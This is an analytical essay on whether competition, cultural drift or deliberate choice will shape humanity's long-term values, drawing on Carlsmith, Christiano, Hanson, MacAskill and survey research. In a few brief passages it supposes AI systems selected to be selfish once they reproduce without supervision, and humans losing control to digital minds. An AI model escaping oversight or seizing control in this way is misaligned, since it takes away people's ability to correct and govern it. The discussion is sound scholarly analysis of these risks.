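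Even so, small differences in speed can decide who arrives first. Over a billion light years, a probe at 99.9 percent of light speed arrives four million years before one at 99.5 percent. Competitors therefore still have an incentive to burn more despite diminishing returns, though a speed limit that all of them could reach would remove it. Rules still matter in Sandberg's account, because poor ones could lead to enormous waste once settlers are too far apart to enforce anything, and using resources early instead of in the far future could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰.

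### Races that everyone wants to stop, and rivals that don't

In *Can Goodness Compete?*, a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two problems that people often confuse. One is the negative-sum race, which leaves every party worse off than some available alternative. Two countries that build huge arsenals against each other would both prefer small arsenals and more money for other things. Colonists racing to expand would likewise all prefer to expand slowly and waste less. Coordination can end these races because nobody wants them. Carlsmith acknowledges that coordinating is hard but is optimistic about avoiding many of these races.

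The harder problem arises if good values are a handicap. The strategy-stealing assumption, which Carlsmith credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is roughly that they are not, because agents with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use. For example, an agent that wants to fill the universe with happiness and one that wants to fill it with paperclips would gather resources, defend them and make deals in the same way. They would differ only in how they finally used those resources.

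Carlsmith's main counterexample is the "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, a locust might burn it all to reach the next one 1 percent faster. Even the paperclip maker would find that crazy, because it wants the galaxy for paperclips, and it would gladly agree to a truce. The locust has no reason to agree, because it wants to burn resources.

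The threat from locusts is separate from the question of whether human beings can compete as workers. Carlsmith is confident that they eventually can't, because AI systems will do nearly every job better. But people might still get what they value through the work of AI systems, just as parents who aren't good at fighting can protect their children by hiring a security guard. Locusts are a threat even if that arrangement works perfectly.

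He lists several other ways in which the strategy-stealing assumption could fail:

- Agents who refuse to lie, cheat or steal may lose to agents who are willing to.
- The most competitive strategy may itself involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. Liberal societies have done well for about a century, but that is little evidence about all the political systems that are possible.
- Good agents may have to protect frail biological humans, which gives their enemies an extra target.
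- An agent that doesn't care what its successors value can save the cost of controlling them.
- Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others.
- Agents who reflect less or take more risks may get ahead, even if they are making mistakes by their own standards.

A commenter on the talk adds that a weak agent might be able to destroy everything by triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state. If so, good agents would have to guard against this everywhere.

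Some of these handicaps could affect bad agents too. A tyrant may have scruples of a sort, or a fragile population to protect. Carlsmith admits that he has made his case easier by choosing which rival good values face. It would be surprising if no possible values had any advantage over good ones, but real competition may never produce a rival with such values. There may also be no single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

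Setting out early may also be less of an advantage than it looks. Sandberg calculates that on a journey of a billion light years, it is worth waiting a year for a speed gain of one part in a billion. That leaves some time for reflection, at least if technology is still improving.

A gradual shift towards locusts is a more realistic worry than their sudden arrival. People normally want power for the sake of other things. Anyone who starts to want it for its own sake may gain a slight advantage, and Carlsmith thinks selection could build on such changes.

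Whether competition favours good values may depend on who does the selecting. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich examine the claim that natural selection will make AI systems selfish. They point out that dog breeders have produced meek and obedient animals by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Developers have so far had similar control over which AI systems get built and released, and Boudry and Friederich argue that even ruthless competition among companies need not favour selfish products. They agree that selection would become dangerous if AI systems began to reproduce and compete without supervision. They also note that some breeders want aggressive dogs, so this control is only as good as the aims of the people who have it. If those people compete with one another, selection could still act on them.

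### The case that patience wins

Christiano argued in 2013 that selection does not favour selfishness as such. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to survive, gather resources and resist rivals as someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves. He argued that altruists have often lost out because few creatures plan far ahead. Those who enjoyed helping others helped those around them straight away, while those who liked power acquired it. Altruists who understood this problem could seek power first and help later.

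Christiano argued that selection favours patience. If two equally wealthy investors both earn 5 percent a year, but one spends 4 percent of her wealth each year and the other spends 1 percent, the patient investor will be about 19 times richer after a century. People who care about the distant future may also have more children to influence it, or use their political power to shape institutions instead of winning this year's disputes. The most influential people in a thousand years would then be those whose predecessors cared about what happened that far ahead. Christiano thought that humanity's long-term preferences were only modestly worse than his own, so he expected the future to be good.

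Carl Shulman made a similar argument about space in 2012. He compared a civilisation that wants happy lives with one that wants only to expand. The first can expand at nearly full speed and turn to happiness later, so its probes need only carry some extra instructions. If these slow a probe by one part in a trillion, it arrives less than four days late after a journey of ten billion light years. Chance delays would matter far more. A slightly slower civilisation would lose an endless race, but the expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go. Neither civilisation has a reason to burn the last reachable galaxies, because there is nowhere further to go.

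Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, divides Christiano's argument into three premises and disputes them all. The first is that people who care about the long term will have more influence than people who don't. Crawford objects that thoughtful people with long-term concerns have more reason to hesitate, because they know that drastic action could have terrible consequences and that they might reject their present values on reflection. Someone with short-term aims may also affect the distant future without caring about it, by reshaping institutions for personal advantage.

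Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, has a different objection. In *The Future of Darwinism* (2013), he doubts that thinking a million years ahead helps much against corporations and wealthy people who plan shrewdly over shorter periods. Egoists who expect to live for billions of years would also be as patient as any altruist, so if the most patient people do win, they could be very selfish.

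Sandberg's calculations provide some support for patience, at least in space. In one example, a well-resourced group launches at once and reaches a target 200 light years away in 240 years. A slower group would take 361 years if it also launched at once, but it can arrive in 214 by first gathering resources from nearby stars. The first group could have done this too, though, so the advantage comes from planning well rather than from having good values.

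The second premise is that people who care about the long term have reasonably good values. To test it, Crawford uses the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

dx/dt = x(f − f̄).

Here *x* is a group's share of the population, *f* is the rate at which it spreads and *f̄* is the average rate across all groups. A group's share grows whenever it spreads faster than average.

Suppose first that people with good long-term values make up 1 percent of the population and everyone else cares only about the short term. If the long-term group spreads 50 percent faster each year, its share reaches 10 percent in about five years and 60 percent in ten. With an advantage of 10 percent, it takes about 17 years to reach even 5 percent. (Crawford's text gives seven, which does not fit the equation.) If the group keeps any advantage, it eventually makes up almost the whole population.

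Crawford then adds fanatics, who also care about the distant future but want something terrible. They start at 0.2 percent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.8, compared with 1.5 for people with good values and 1 for everyone else. The share of people with good values rises to just over 20 percent and then falls. By the twentieth period, patient people have taken over, but the fanatics make up nearly 99 percent of the population.

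These rates are invented, and Crawford finds it implausible that one fanatical group would keep such an advantage. In another of his examples, ten fanatical groups start with 9.5 percent of the population each and take turns to spread quickly. At every moment one of them is spreading faster than the people with good values, who start with 5 percent. But each fanatical group shrinks between its booms, while the people with good values grow steadily and make up more than 90 percent of the population after ten periods. The outcome depends on average growth over the long run, and the historical evidence on that is mixed. Fanatical movements have spread quickly in times of fear and upheaval, and a few ruthless people can seize power without many followers. But people with good values may be better at cooperating and at forming accurate beliefs.

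Christiano's third premise is that the future will be good if people with good values control it. Crawford replies that they might fail to give AI systems their values, or might succeed and later realise that those values were mistaken. He adds that there are more ways for the future to go badly than to go well. He concludes that we have no principled way to assign a precise probability to a good future. This undermines confidence in Christiano's conclusion, but it does not support the belief that competition will destroy everything worthwhile.

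Shulman's argument depends less on who spreads fastest, since good values only have to keep pace. But it does require the probes to keep their original goals for billions of years. Bostrom agrees that error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfect, though he warns that goals might still change as minds learn, gain new abilities and combine with one another. The argument also assumes that burning whole galaxies adds very little speed. If it added 1 percent, as in Carlsmith's example, a locust would be about ten million light years ahead after a billion years. The same commenter who raised vacuum decay thinks it about 80 percent likely that defenders will have the advantage in space, in which case locusts could not simply take what others had already settled.

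Even if all this works out, Shulman's argument shows only that good values can keep the share they start with. In the simplest version of Sandberg's race, the group that starts with more resources wins, whatever it values. Tomasik expects altruism to survive as a minority value, and his starting guess is that the far future will have a similar mix of egoism and altruism to powerful people today. He thinks cooperation among the powerful will probably persist because it is useful to them, but compassion for the powerless, such as animals, may be a by-product of human evolution that later competition removes.

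### What a highly competitive world might keep

Carlsmith thinks that a world of unrestrained competition could be really bad, but he warns against assuming that it would be worthless. Locusts would need advanced technology to cross space and defeat one another, so they would probably become as intelligent as they could and keep adding to their knowledge. Different strategies might also flourish in different places, making their world more like a changing ecosystem than an expanse of identical machines.

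Consciousness might survive too. Nobody knows what produces it, but perhaps any mind that can model itself and reflect on its own thoughts is conscious. If so, competition could not remove consciousness without also removing useful abilities, and Bostrom's first scenario would not happen. If consciousness instead depends on some dispensable feature of human brains, competition might well eliminate it. Carlsmith considers the question wide open.

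He is less hopeful about other goods. Pleasure might accompany getting what one wants, but he finds this harder to argue. Efficient things can be beautiful, as a gazelle is, though missiles and factories are less encouraging examples. Cooperation helps those who can return a favour, which gives nobody a reason to be kind to the weak. More generally, he worries that if competition selects strongly enough for only one of two things that usually occur together, the other may be lost. People have friends partly because friendship is useful, but a competitor that found a more efficient way to get the same benefits would not need friends.

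These possibilities matter less if only near-perfect futures are worth much, because a world that kept consciousness and knowledge but lost love and enjoyment would still be far from the best. On less demanding views, such a world might keep much of its value. But whether it is good for consciousness to survive depends on what conscious beings feel. Assadi suggests that competition might give digital workers more joy in their work or more fear of doing it badly, and either could make them productive. For anyone who gives great weight to suffering, a world of frightened workers could be worse than Bostrom's world with nobody in it. Tomasik would be more hopeful about a future without this kind of competition, but he still expects suffering there, since minds may need it to learn quickly and people might choose to simulate the natural world, including its suffering.

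## How values change when nobody steers them

Competition changes values by letting one group displace another, but values also change inside groups that no rival threatens. Over the past century, for example, people in rich countries came to marry later. Three different causes could have produced the same marriage records. Fashion might have moved towards late marriage by chance, and could just as easily have moved the other way. Longer schooling and contraception might have made waiting more sensible for people whose aims hadn't changed. Or people might have watched early marriages fail and concluded that they would choose better when they were older.

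### Drift, adaptation and learning

Values drift because children copy their elders imperfectly, and because one faction happens to win a dispute that another could have won. These changes don't tend towards what is good or away from it. A society close to the ideal will usually drift further from it, since most directions lead away, while one far from the ideal has nearly even odds of getting closer. How far values can drift depends on whether anything pulls them back.

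Values can change as much as the technology and wealth they adapt to. They usually shift toward whatever the new conditions reward, which may be good or bad. Farming made slavery and rigid hierarchies common, while industrial wealth made leisure and schooling easier to afford.

Learning from argument and experience tends to improve values, but only if people find arguments persuasive because they are sound. Someone who thinks fish can't feel pain may give up fishing after reading the evidence, but people can also talk themselves into whatever suits them. Learning should slow down as fewer mistakes remain, though nobody knows which values people would end up with.

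In *Mistaking Context for Virtue* (2026), the economist Robin Hanson imagines giving a large group of elites from 1700 today's technology, wealth and factual knowledge, but no contact with anyone alive now. They would change much of their behaviour even if they kept their values. Any remaining difference between their behaviour and ours would show how much values have changed. Hanson expects a big difference, but nobody can run the experiment, and the difference could come from either drift or moral arguments made since 1700.

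He also suggests that people mistake adaptation for moral learning. Elites who stayed longer in education married later for practical reasons. Onlookers missed those reasons, took late marriage for a sign of maturity and copied it, which convinced the elites that they had been right. In *Moralized Trends Are Often Extended*, Hanson describes this as a multiplier. If every change led to a further change half as large, the total would be twice the original. One of his readers suggests testing the idea by checking whether people close to the elite, who can see the practical reasons, moralise the new behaviour less than people further away.

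### How far and how fast values move

A commenter in the thread under Garfinkel's comment, *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, asked whether human values would drift arbitrarily far if technology stopped developing. The commenter doubted it, because they thought human values 150,000 years ago and today are not all that different on an absolute scale. Garfinkel replied, "Certainly not arbitrarily far."

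The thread also quotes Hanson, who sees no obvious limit to the values that human culture can express. Garfinkel thinks human biology at least strongly favours some values over others. If he is right, the variance of drift eventually stops growing, which in the earlier model greatly weakens the case for lock-in. But biology can limit drift only while it stays the same. Hanson expects genetic engineering to loosen the limits, and Garfinkel notes that AI systems need not share human biases.

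Garfinkel claims that technology has changed societies more than drift has. To illustrate, he compares the average society of 10,000 BC with that of AD 1000, and guesses that they would have differed less than half as much without technological and economic change. On his account, the move to farming was a significant cause of people becoming keener on slavery and less egalitarian, and those changes in values did not cause the move. The estimate is an intuition, and he accepts that some arbitrary differences last a long time. Europe, for example, has been mostly Christian and the Middle East mostly Muslim for more than a thousand years. The commenter agrees about the past but expects changes in values to matter more as people gain power over their surroundings.

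A simple model in Nunn (2022), *On the Dynamics of Human Behavior*, illustrates how slowly old practices can disappear. In the model, some people copy a random member of the previous generation, while the rest make the effort to find out which of two practices suits present conditions. If a share *x* of people copy, a share xⁿ still follow the old practice *n* generations after conditions change. When 80 percent copy, about half the population still follows the old practice after three generations, and 11 percent after ten. When 40 percent copy, only 6 percent follow it after three.

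More people copy tradition when the world is stable. Suppose the effort of finding the right choice uses up half the benefit of making it. By Nunn's formula, 89 percent of people copy if each generation has a 10 percent chance of a shock, but only 33 percent do if the chance is 40 percent. Societies in a fast-changing world should therefore rely less on tradition and adjust sooner. But the model assumes that each person can discover the right answer and act on it alone, which is often untrue of moral norms.

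Real cultures can be very persistent. Nunn cites studies of immigrants' descendants which find that conditions in the country their ancestors left still affect how many children they have, whether women work and how much people trust one another. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, find that societies descended from more diverse prehistoric populations have more varied cultures today, including their norms and values. This suggests that the amount of disagreement in a society can have very old causes, but not that any particular value has lasted since prehistory.

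Recent changes look less random. In *Staying Like Foragers* (2026), Hanson argues that farming forced people to accept hierarchy, hard work and strict self-control, and that people have returned to more natural forager habits now that they are rich enough to. He asked three language models to list a hundred cultural changes in the West for each of four periods and to classify them. Of the changes they could classify, 37 percent were towards forager ways in 1400–1726, 59 and then 65 percent in the next two centuries, and 89 percent in the century to 2026. Drift would give about 50 percent if the changes were independent. They probably aren't, and the models both chose the examples and scored them, so this is weak evidence. If Hanson is right, though, the past century's changes were mostly adaptation to wealth, and they could reverse if people became poor again.

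### Hanson's argument that cultural evolution has broken down

Hanson nevertheless calls his larger theory "cultural drift". In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235* (2024), he uses "drift" for any change that neither follows a pattern built in by past selection nor spreads because it helps a culture succeed. This includes activist campaigns and some returns to human nature, as well as random change.

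The theory starts from the idea that humans owe their success mainly to copying one another. People often copy useful customs without knowing why they are useful. In Nunn's example, cooks in most of Latin America traditionally boil maize with limestone or ash. This prevents pellagra, a disease caused by a vitamin deficiency, although the people who kept up the custom didn't know that. Hanson thinks selection preserved good customs because groups with harmful ones tended to shrink and be absorbed by their neighbours.

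Some customs can vary from person to person or from firm to firm, and Hanson thinks these still evolve well. Others can change only when a whole society changes them. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, his example is organ donation rules, where nearly the whole world follows the same policy and only Iran differs. Selection can improve these customs only if there are many separate societies and the less successful ones lose out. Hanson believes this kind of selection matters more than selection within societies. He points out that industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few big ones, even though innovations spread more easily inside a big firm.

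*Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*, his short statement from October 2026, says cultural evolution needs variation, selection and stability. He thinks all three have weakened a lot since about 1700, while people have become more willing to change their culture.

| Condition | Around 1700 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Number of separate cultures | Hundreds of thousands, mostly peasant communities | A hundred or so nations, merging into a few world cultures |
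| Selection among them | Frequent war, famine and pandemics | Cultures almost never die |
| Time for the world economy to double | About 1,000 years | About 20 years |
| Attitude to changing core values | Reluctant | Activists who change them become heroes |

He concludes that norms which vary only on a large scale are drifting away from what helps a society survive. His main evidence is falling fertility, since healthy species don't normally decline in times of peace and plenty. He says that annual births peaked in 2016, and he expects world population to start falling in about thirty years and innovation then to slow to a stop. The Amish and the Haredim, two insular religious groups, double in number every twenty years. At that rate, a group of one million would pass eight billion in about 260 years.

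*Our Big Oops* (2025) predicts that once these groups dominate the world, they will become rich and peaceful, merge into a new world culture and start to drift too. Civilisations could keep rising and falling in this way indefinitely.

Hanson softened the argument in November 2026. In *Cultural Scope*, he notes that people no longer expect tradition to settle most technical and business practices, so culture fixes fewer features of life than it once did. With fewer features to drift, the damage is probably smaller. The earlier model adds up squared losses on separate features, so halving the number of features that drift would halve the total loss from drift.

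### Is low fertility a symptom of drift?

People might have fewer children because their old habits no longer lead to children in new conditions. Contraception lets people have sex without having children, and pensions mean they no longer need children to support them in old age. In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* (2026), Hanson lists nine such explanations and accepts that they may be right. These are cases of adaptation, so falling fertility alone can't show that values are changing at random.

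He replies that stronger selection would correct the misfiring sooner. He estimates that correction would take 50 years under a healthy process and 275 under today's. He got the ratio by asking five language models for it and taking the median answer, so the ratio adds little to his own judgement.

Selection among ideas could even cause low fertility. People now learn most of their norms from outside the family, so a norm can spread quickly if those who hold it spend their time promoting it instead of raising children. If so, competition among norms is strong but no longer favours norms that help families and societies last. *The sterile society* (Tan, 2026) similarly argues that in modern life in general, people and organisations compete over simple stand-ins for what they want, which removes the variety that long-term adaptation depends on. Tan blames excessive selection and Hanson blames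 weak selection, but both could be right, because selection may be very strong for whatever attracts attention this year and very weak for whatever keeps a society going for centuries.

The prediction that innovation will stop depends on further assumptions. Hanson's interviewer, who accepts much of the diagnosis, calls this prediction the weakest part of the case in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*. The economic model behind the prediction comes from Charles Jones, who wrote that his results were not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, think universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation less sensitive to population. Hanson answers that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. The interviewer adds that AI could make up for a shrinking population. Hanson agreed in principle but doubted that cheap human-level AI would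 arrive within the 50 to 100 years available. His doubt looks much less justified now, because AI systems already do much research that recently needed people.

The growth of religious groups may not spread their values permanently either. The interviewer notes that the Puritans who arrived on the *Mayflower* were also insular and had many children. By some counts, a tenth of Americans descend from them, and many of those descendants are now thoroughly liberal. A reader of the forum post *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* similarly expects liberal groups to split off from the Amish as the Amish grow.

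The post raises the question of why any of this is a problem, since selection seems to be working as it should if fertile religious cultures replace ours. Hanson replied that people who value things about their present culture have reason to want it to survive, and that the fall of such a global culture would be widely destructive. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the argument depend on present values. An impartial judge would first have to know whether the culture being lost was better than its replacement. A reader found a similar disagreement in *Hanson-Caplan*, where Caplan took it for granted that Western culture is winning because it is better, while Hanson expects insular religious cultures to replace it. Both trends are possible at once, because a culture can gain converts faster than it loses them and still have too few children.

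### When less competition means more drift

Bostrom and Carlsmith worry that competition will select for values that hardly anyone would choose, while Hanson worries that there is too little selection among cultures. He sees the fear of competition as part of the problem. He thinks foragers watched constantly for anyone who might gain dangerous power, and that modern elites have inherited this instinct and so over-regulate firms and new technologies.

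A measure against one danger can therefore make the other worse. A singleton could end wars and wasteful races to expand, but it might also leave a single world culture with no rivals to replace it if it went wrong. Strong defences could preserve many different cultures, because nobody could conquer them, but they would also keep failing cultures alive. Hanson says breaking the world into insular groups would help restore cultural variety but greatly reduce innovation. Reviving poverty, war and disease might restore selection, but with harms he calls severe.

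The choice between drift and selection depends on how far the values that survive best are from good values. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that strong selection holds values around a point 3 units from the ideal, with a remaining variance of 1, so the expected loss is 9 + 1 = 10. Suppose also that values are now 1 unit from the ideal and that, without selection, drift adds 0.5 of variance each century. Drift then does less harm than selection for the first eighteen centuries. If the values that survive best are only 1 unit from the ideal, the loss under selection is 2, and drift becomes worse after two centuries. Hanson's evidence is mostly about whether our norms help us survive, and is much less informative about this distance.

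In *The End Of Culture* (2026), he argues for replacing accidental cultural change with deliberate steering. He no longer wants to bring back blind selection, and he sets aside both social collapse and fragmentation. People would have to learn how to manage culture, build more competent governments and come to value adaptation more. Among other things, he proposes betting markets on the future success of small groups, whose leaders would be rewarded when the estimates rise and fired when they fall.

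This would be a chosen future in Assadi's sense, but survival would come first. Hanson also suggests letting capitalism run nearly everything, and says drift might end soon after AI systems replace humans throughout the economy. Bostrom's two disaster scenarios begin in much the same way, with digital workers under intense economic competition. Hanson's remedy could therefore bring about the default future that Bostrom fears, unless people also decided which values to protect from competition.

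Deliberate steering is also hard to do well. Company managers have more power over their staff than governments have over citizens, and they can make a great deal of money by stopping a firm's culture from decaying. Yet Jim Rutt, the podcast's host, who led two corporate turnarounds, guessed that only about a third of attempts succeed, and Hanson suspected that even this was generous. In one of Rutt's successes, only 10 of the original 110 employees remained after a year, and a country can't replace its people like that. In *Skinner, Stewart, Wilson on Deliberate Culture* (2026), Hanson surveys four earlier writers who wanted to manage cultural evolution and finds that none explained how to stop leaders from pretending to manage it while serving themselves.

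### Moral progress as evidence about the default

The abolition of slavery is an example of unsteered change that improved values. Slavery was legal across much of the world for thousands of years. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, and by 1888, when Brazil freed its last slaves, slavery was illegal throughout the Americas. The campaigners acted deliberately, but their success still counts as part of the default outcome. Abolition suggests that leaving decisions open gives later generations a chance to correct terrible mistakes.

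Slavery first became common through unsteered change, and it lasted far longer than the time since abolition. Anyone who counts abolition in favour of unsteered change has to count the spread of slavery against it.

Our approval of abolition is also weak evidence that it was a real improvement because, as Forethought noted, we would probably approve of our values wherever they had gone. Hanson observes that changes in values usually end a fight between factions, and that the winners then explain why everyone should be glad of the result. Suppose we would approve of a real improvement 95 percent of the time and of a random change 90 percent of the time. If the two were equally likely at the start, our approval would raise the probability of a real improvement from 50 percent to only about 51 percent.

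We have evidence beyond our own approval that abolishing slavery was a real improvement. Enslaved people escaped and rebelled when they could, long before anyone could have taught them modern values. Many defenders of slavery also relied on false beliefs about the abilities of the people they enslaved, so abolition looks more like a result of correcting those beliefs than a random change of taste. If such evidence were three times as likely after a real improvement as after a random change, it would raise a 50 percent chance that the change was an improvement to 75 percent. We also don't approve of every change that shaped us. Many people who grew up with factory farming think it is a moral disaster.

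Whether the improvement lasts depends on what caused it. Historians disagree about how much of abolition came from moral argument and how much from economic change. If people learned that slavery was wrong, they might remember that in a poorer world, but if they gave it up mainly because industrial societies could easily do without it, harsher competition might bring it back. Hanson warns that democracy, gender equality and open inquiry were rare in earlier cultures, and that they will last only as part of cultures that can survive. He quotes an account in which humans were broadly egalitarian until about twelve thousand years ago, though one of his readers asks how anyone could know this. If the account is right, forager equality lasted much longer than modern equality has so far, but still gave way to hierarchy after farming spread.

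## How well the present generation would choose

Unsteered change brought slavery and later ended it, so the default has a mixed record. Whether a deliberate choice would do better depends on who makes it and how. People in a generation want different things, most know little about the long-run consequences of their actions, a few hold most of the power, and some procedure has to turn their disagreements into a decision. The choice can go wrong at any of these four points. If each independently had a 70 percent chance of going well, all four would go well about 24 percent of the time.

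### What people say they want

Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked 2,392 people in nine countries and regions how much of various good things they would choose if they could have any amount (*How much is enough in a perfect world?*). The typical answer was 70 to 80 percent of the maximum. Fewer than one in ten wanted happiness with no sadness ever. When people were asked to imagine a pill for eternal youth, the median wish was to live 120 years, and 29 percent wanted to live forever. Anyone who fixed the median answer permanently would therefore disappoint a large minority. In a second study, of 6,239 people in 27 countries, national averages for the ideal society ranged from 61 out of 100 in South Korea to 82 in the Philippines.

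People also care about their descendants. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025), in *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, had about 500 Americans rate their moral concern for each of the next 50 generations. On average, their concern extended 28 generations, or about 700 years, and they thought the government should consider 16 generations when it makes laws. A second sample guessed that other Americans would say 21 and 13. The scale stopped at 50 generations, so some people's concern may

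extend further than it could measure. Even so, a lock-in that lasted a million years would mostly affect people born long after the 50th generation.

The Conversation's *Society actually does want policies that benefit future generations* describes a study of choices over a much shorter period. Only a minority picked the policy that favoured their own generation. The most popular policy gave something to all three generations, with the most going to the grandchildren.

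People can care about future generations without knowing what would be good for them, and many have no settled view about it. Respondents to a survey called *The long-term future* favoured humanity spreading to other solar systems more strongly than they favoured a population of ten billion over one billion. These answers seem somewhat inconsistent, though some respondents may have misunderstood the questions. In a 2023 American survey, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, 71 percent agreed that sentient AIs would deserve respect, but only 38 percent favoured legal rights for them. Moral concern for such AIs had risen significantly since 2021, so a decision that locked in public opinion in 2021 would have been out of step with it within two years.

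Evidence on whether people would bind later generations is mostly indirect. The political scientists Brown and Krewson found in experiments that Americans are more willing to let judges strike down laws, and to interpret a constitution as its authors intended, when the constitution is young. People apparently accept instructions more readily from recent predecessors than from distant ones, so they should expect their own instructions to lose authority over time.

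In *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* (2023), Beth Barnes, Marius Hobbhahn and a co-author asked 1,000 Americans how AI assistants, government advisers and robots should decide what to aim for. According to the summary in *Aligned with who?*, respondents least liked the current way of choosing AI systems' values and seemed open to processes for finding better ones. But *Preferences for the long-term future* warns that most research of this kind has used small, unrepresentative samples, and that the far future may be too unfamiliar for people's answers about it to mean much.

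### How narrow the target may be

Half-formed values matter more if few kinds of future are nearly as good as the best, as Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia*. They call a future mostly great if it is worth more than half as much as the best one humanity could realistically reach, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They consider mostly great futures a narrow target if humanity would reach one less than about 1 percent of the time with nobody trying harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome.

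Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a single flaw can spoil a future that otherwise looks splendid, and that its inhabitants might not notice. Even if everyone is rich, free and content, there may be far too few people, or far too many. People may own billions of digital minds as property, or may give them votes and soon lose control to them. They may pursue bliss when what matters is knowledge and friendship, or the reverse. Moorhouse and MacAskill think there is often no safe option. For example, if people leave distant stars alone, they either preserve nature or waste nearly everything, depending on which moral view is right.

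The product of five factors described earlier is a simple version of this argument. If the factors are independent, only about 0.6 percent of futures are mostly great. If a society that did well on one factor always did equally well on the other four, about 13 percent would be. The true share is probably somewhere in between, since a society wise enough to treat digital minds well may also be wise about population. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model leaves out futures worse than extinction, because none of its factors can be negative. It also points out that the result depends heavily on the number of factors, which could run to hundreds. With only 67, the average future would be worth less than 10⁻²⁰ of the maximum.

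Moorhouse and MacAskill's other argument concerns how value grows with resources. If value is proportional to resources, a perfect society that fills only the Milky Way achieves about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. To come close to the best possible future, people would also have to use those galaxies for almost exactly the right thing, since the best uses are probably far better than typical ones.

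We could avoid this by putting a ceiling on value. But if the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which probably contains a lot of other life, humanity's contribution is so small that value still grows almost in proportion to it. If the ceiling applies only to what humanity adds, the result depends on how we count bad things. Suppose that one star system of happy people is enough for a mostly great future, and that we count good and bad things separately, each with its own ceiling. Then one star system's worth of bad things would prevent a mostly great future, even if a civilisation had filled the rest of the reachable universe with good things.

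Adding good and bad together before applying the ceiling makes the target much wider. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this odd too, because if a million galaxies of happiness exactly balanced a million galaxies of misery, adding one happy star system would change the total from worthless to mostly great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion depends on measuring value by gambles. Many people would disagree with it, because they would take a guaranteed wonderful future over a 60 percent chance of the best one and a 40 percent chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious. They suspect that the best futures seem closer than they are because people keep finding new room for improvement once they get what they wanted.

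### Would people come to agree?

A mostly great future could be a small target and still be easy to hit if enough people aimed at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers whether most people with power would reach accurate moral views and act on them. They would also need to want whatever is best, even if it differed from what they had supposed. Someone who would keep helping the poor after learning that something else was better does not have this motive. If such moral convergence were likely, even a dictator might bring about a mostly great future, and a surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought so.

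Forethought disagrees. People already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may end once everyone has plenty of them. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move much further apart as they do more. Some of today's agreement is the result of pressure. In 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

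Past moral progress is a doubtful guide as well. Much of it happened because mistreated people protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens can't do that, and people slaughter some 200 million a day. Digital servants wouldn't protest either if their designers had made them enjoy servitude.

AI advisers could settle many disputes in which people disagree only because they expect different results, as two people might about legalising euthanasia. But even if two people both became classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, they could still disagree about what happiness is, which experiences contain the most of it and what kind of mind produces it most efficiently. Forethought sees no reason to expect them to agree unless something about the world leads people to one answer.

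People who did agree might not act on it. Someone may suspect that, after endless reflection, they would no longer give their partner's interests special weight, and still buy their partner a birthday present. Wealth may not make people much more generous either, although in theory even a weak wish to do good should guide most of their further spending once they have all they want for themselves. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at 5 percent, and give away only about $50 billion a year.

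Forethought thinks people are unlikely to reach a mostly great future without aiming at it, even though people who mainly wanted to enrich themselves have made the world far richer. Self-interest gives people little reason to create additional happy lives, for example, and may even give them reason to create miserable ones.

### What the choosers would know

Good values are of little use to people who don't know how to act on them. *Who Cares About The Future?* reports Hanson's informal polls on what people most try to promote through their actions. In 2,932 responses, deep values ranked second and moral norms fifth, ahead of family, nation and DNA. But Hanson noted that people's usual efforts could plausibly have much long-term effect only on items well down the list, such as family and nation.

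False beliefs can also be convenient. People who profit from digital workers have a motive to believe that the workers have no moral claims, and they could train their AI advisers to agree. Politicians already tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and to ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is wrong.

Choosers who know all the facts may still be unsure how to act on their moral doubts. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe option with a gamble. The safe option gives a 90 percent chance of their common-sense utopia, a 5 percent chance of the best future and a 5 percent chance of extinction. The gamble gives a 70 percent chance of the best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of the worst future. If value has no upper or lower limit, the gamble is worth 0.6 and the safe option only 0.05, because the utopia is worth very little compared with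 what is possible. If value has both limits, the safe option is worth 0.77 and the gamble 0.6. If value has only an upper limit, the gamble is worth about −1,000.

Two people who had the same facts and thought these three views equally likely could still make opposite choices, depending on how they weighed the views against one another. Simple averaging favours the safe option by a huge margin, while a method that Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible favours the gamble.

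### Who would hold the power

Very few people may get to choose. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that rapid progress in AI could soon turn a small lead into a decisive one. Even if no small group seizes control, he expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all the others.

He thinks a sole ruler would choose worse than an average person. People who seek and win supreme power are more likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, which raises the risk of extreme cruelty, such as torturing enemies for entertainment. Moral progress often depends on having to defend one's views in open debate, and a dictator never has to hear an opposing argument. Finally, under a dictatorship, people with different values lose what they could have gained by trading with one another.

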